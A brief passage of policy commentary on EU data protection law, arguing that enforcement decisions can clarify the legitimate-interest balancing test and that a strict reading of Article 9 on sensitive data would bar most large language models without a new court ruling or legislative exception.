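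Enforcement is the better way to clarify legitimate interest, because authorities can publish decisions that settle the open questions about the balancing test, which Article 88bis leaves unresolved. For sensitive data, however, consistently enforcing the strict reading of Article 9 would rule out almost every large language model, so developers need either a new ruling from the Court or a new exception from lawmakers.
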